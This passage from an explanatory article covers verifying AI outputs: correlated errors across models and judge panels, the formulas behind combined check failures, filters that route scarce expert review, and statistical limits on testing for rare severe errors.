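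An operator can find the better of two systems by grading only the cases where their final answers differ. Bui and Mai had 48 forecast reports on electricity demand in Singapore, and two review procedures disagreed on five of them. Grading those five showed that the procedures were equally accurate. Grading all 48 showed that each was right on only eight, so on most reports they had agreed on a wrong answer, which grading only the disagreements would have missed.

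### Checks that share a blind spot

Suppose the operator in the example adds a second tool that also misses 20% of errors. If the two tools' misses are independent, the second catches 64 of the 80 errors that the first missed. Together they miss 16, or 4% of the original 400. If both tools miss the same errors, the second catches none of the 80, and the combined miss rate stays at 20%. The second tool may also flag about 279 more correct answers, in which case the operator spends about $1,600 on running it and reviewing false alarms without catching any additional errors.

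Most real pairs fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, the chance that both miss an error is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0.3 makes this 8.8%, more than twice the 4% expected if the misses were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers it to 7.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.3 and reducing each miss rate to 15% lowers it to 6.1%. Making the checks more accurate can therefore help more than making their misses less correlated.

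Gorbett and colleagues found this pattern when they tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict from its hidden states. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

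Contradictory answers can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. This method gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is consistent but wrong.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

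Different models make the same mistakes much more often than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

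In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model that was.

Panels of model judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

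*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no system that picks one of their answers could score above 94.8% on that set. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and mistakes in the answer key would look the same as shared failures. Copies of one model can be especially likely to make the same errors. In a card game described in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model all misjudged a teammate 4.7 to 18.6 times as often, depending on the model, as they would if their errors were independent. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's.

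An operator who checks only the cases where models disagree can therefore miss the worst errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of AI workers that vote. In its most severe setting, 24% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. When the operator could check about a quarter of cases, checking the closest votes left 10.0% of verdicts wrong, checking at random left 9.4%, and checking the unanimous cases first left 6.7%. In a milder setting, checking the closest votes worked best. The operator needs some graded cases to know which setting applies. If the models share many errors, a source they don't control, such as a court database, is likely to add more than another model's opinion.

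### Which tasks resist checking?

Any check needs something to compare the answer with. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* sorts tasks by whether such a standard exists. In arithmetic, or in code with a complete specification, the request contains enough information to determine whether the answer is right. In a factual question or a medical diagnosis, the request may leave out a needed fact, but a search or another test can supply it. In creative writing, even complete information doesn't determine the right answer, because readers disagree about what is good.

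Tasks also differ in how far apart the related parts of an answer are. A program can find many coding errors near where they occur, such as an unclosed bracket or a number where text belongs. But whether a word suits a poem depends on rhymes, theme and tone across the whole poem, including lines the model hasn't written yet. The paper concludes that no check on an unfinished text can judge qualities like these, which would rule out the step-by-step verifiers that help with mathematics.

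The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper measures how strongly words in different positions depend on each other in five sets of texts, and finds tighter local patterns in code and mathematics than in stories and news. The passages it measures are only 32 tokens long, about two sentences, which is too short to show how a whole story fits together. Code also has qualities that depend on the whole program, such as whether a later programmer can understand it.

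Many tasks combine both kinds of quality. A program can check every citation in a legal brief, but whether the argument persuades depends on the whole brief, so an operator can automate the citation check and leave the argument to a lawyer. However, a reader who sees "all citations verified" may trust the argument more, even if nobody has checked it.

### Where to send scarce experts

Some answers need an expert, and a model can produce candidates much faster than experts can read them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed a filter for difficult mathematics, where valid solutions are rare and losing one is costly. They first limit the share of valid solutions that the filter may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, they reject as many invalid ones as possible. The average number of solutions an expert reads for each valid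 one found is then

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − m))

where *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *s* the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and *m* the share of valid ones that it rejects.

OSVerify has two stages. One model splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors at every level. A second examines each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. One confirmed error is enough to reject the solution. Judging one specific suspicion was much easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, OSVerify raised the same model's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90.

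Under the 5% limit, a vote among repeated judgements rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions to Putnam competition problems. OSVerify rejected 70.4%, and 89.6% after further training of its second stage. If one solution in 100 were valid, an expert would read about 65 solutions to find each valid one after the vote, 32 after OSVerify and 12 after the trained version. Across all the benchmarks, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions left for experts by 46% on average, and training raised that to 57%.

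Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the cut-offs using the test solutions. The trained version also accepted 38% of invalid solutions to the research-level problems, so it saves experts time but can't replace them. Still, with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

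This approach suits work where an expert reads everything that passes, so a missed error wastes only the expert's time. In the illustrative example, unflagged answers go straight to users. Such a system needs to do the opposite and set a firm limit on missed errors, then keep false alarms as low as that limit allows.

### Testing for rare, severe errors

The expected-loss calculation can greatly underestimate the loss if a check misses the most expensive errors. Suppose that 10 of the 400 errors in the example cost $10,000 each and the other 390 cost $10 each. The average is about $260, so the tool with review appears to have an expected loss of about $24,000. But if the 80 errors it misses include all ten severe ones, the loss is about $104,000, even though the tool still catches 80% of errors.

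If severe errors occur once in 1,000 answers, a random test of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for interpreting surgical results with no failures. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at that rate there is only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore leaves a rate of up to 1% plausible, and lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

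Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests for harmful outputs. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as a model that fails half as often, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. Kaur stresses that the trials must be roughly independent and resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of each of 30 questions make 3,000 trials, but they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials.

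Failures often cluster, so it is possible to search for them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. The researchers sampled more heavily from versions like these, then corrected the estimate for the extra sampling. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. It also revealed a 2.4-fold difference in failure rate between two models that were both over 99.9% accurate on the same problem. Because the method uses observed failures to decide where to sample, it is little help with a severe error that hasn't yet occurred.

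An operator can test a check by planting severe errors and counting how many it catches. In a hospital, these might be invented allergies or doses ten times too high. A check that catches all of 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of errors like them. Catching all of 300 lowers that limit to about 1%, but only for the kinds of error the operator thought to plant.
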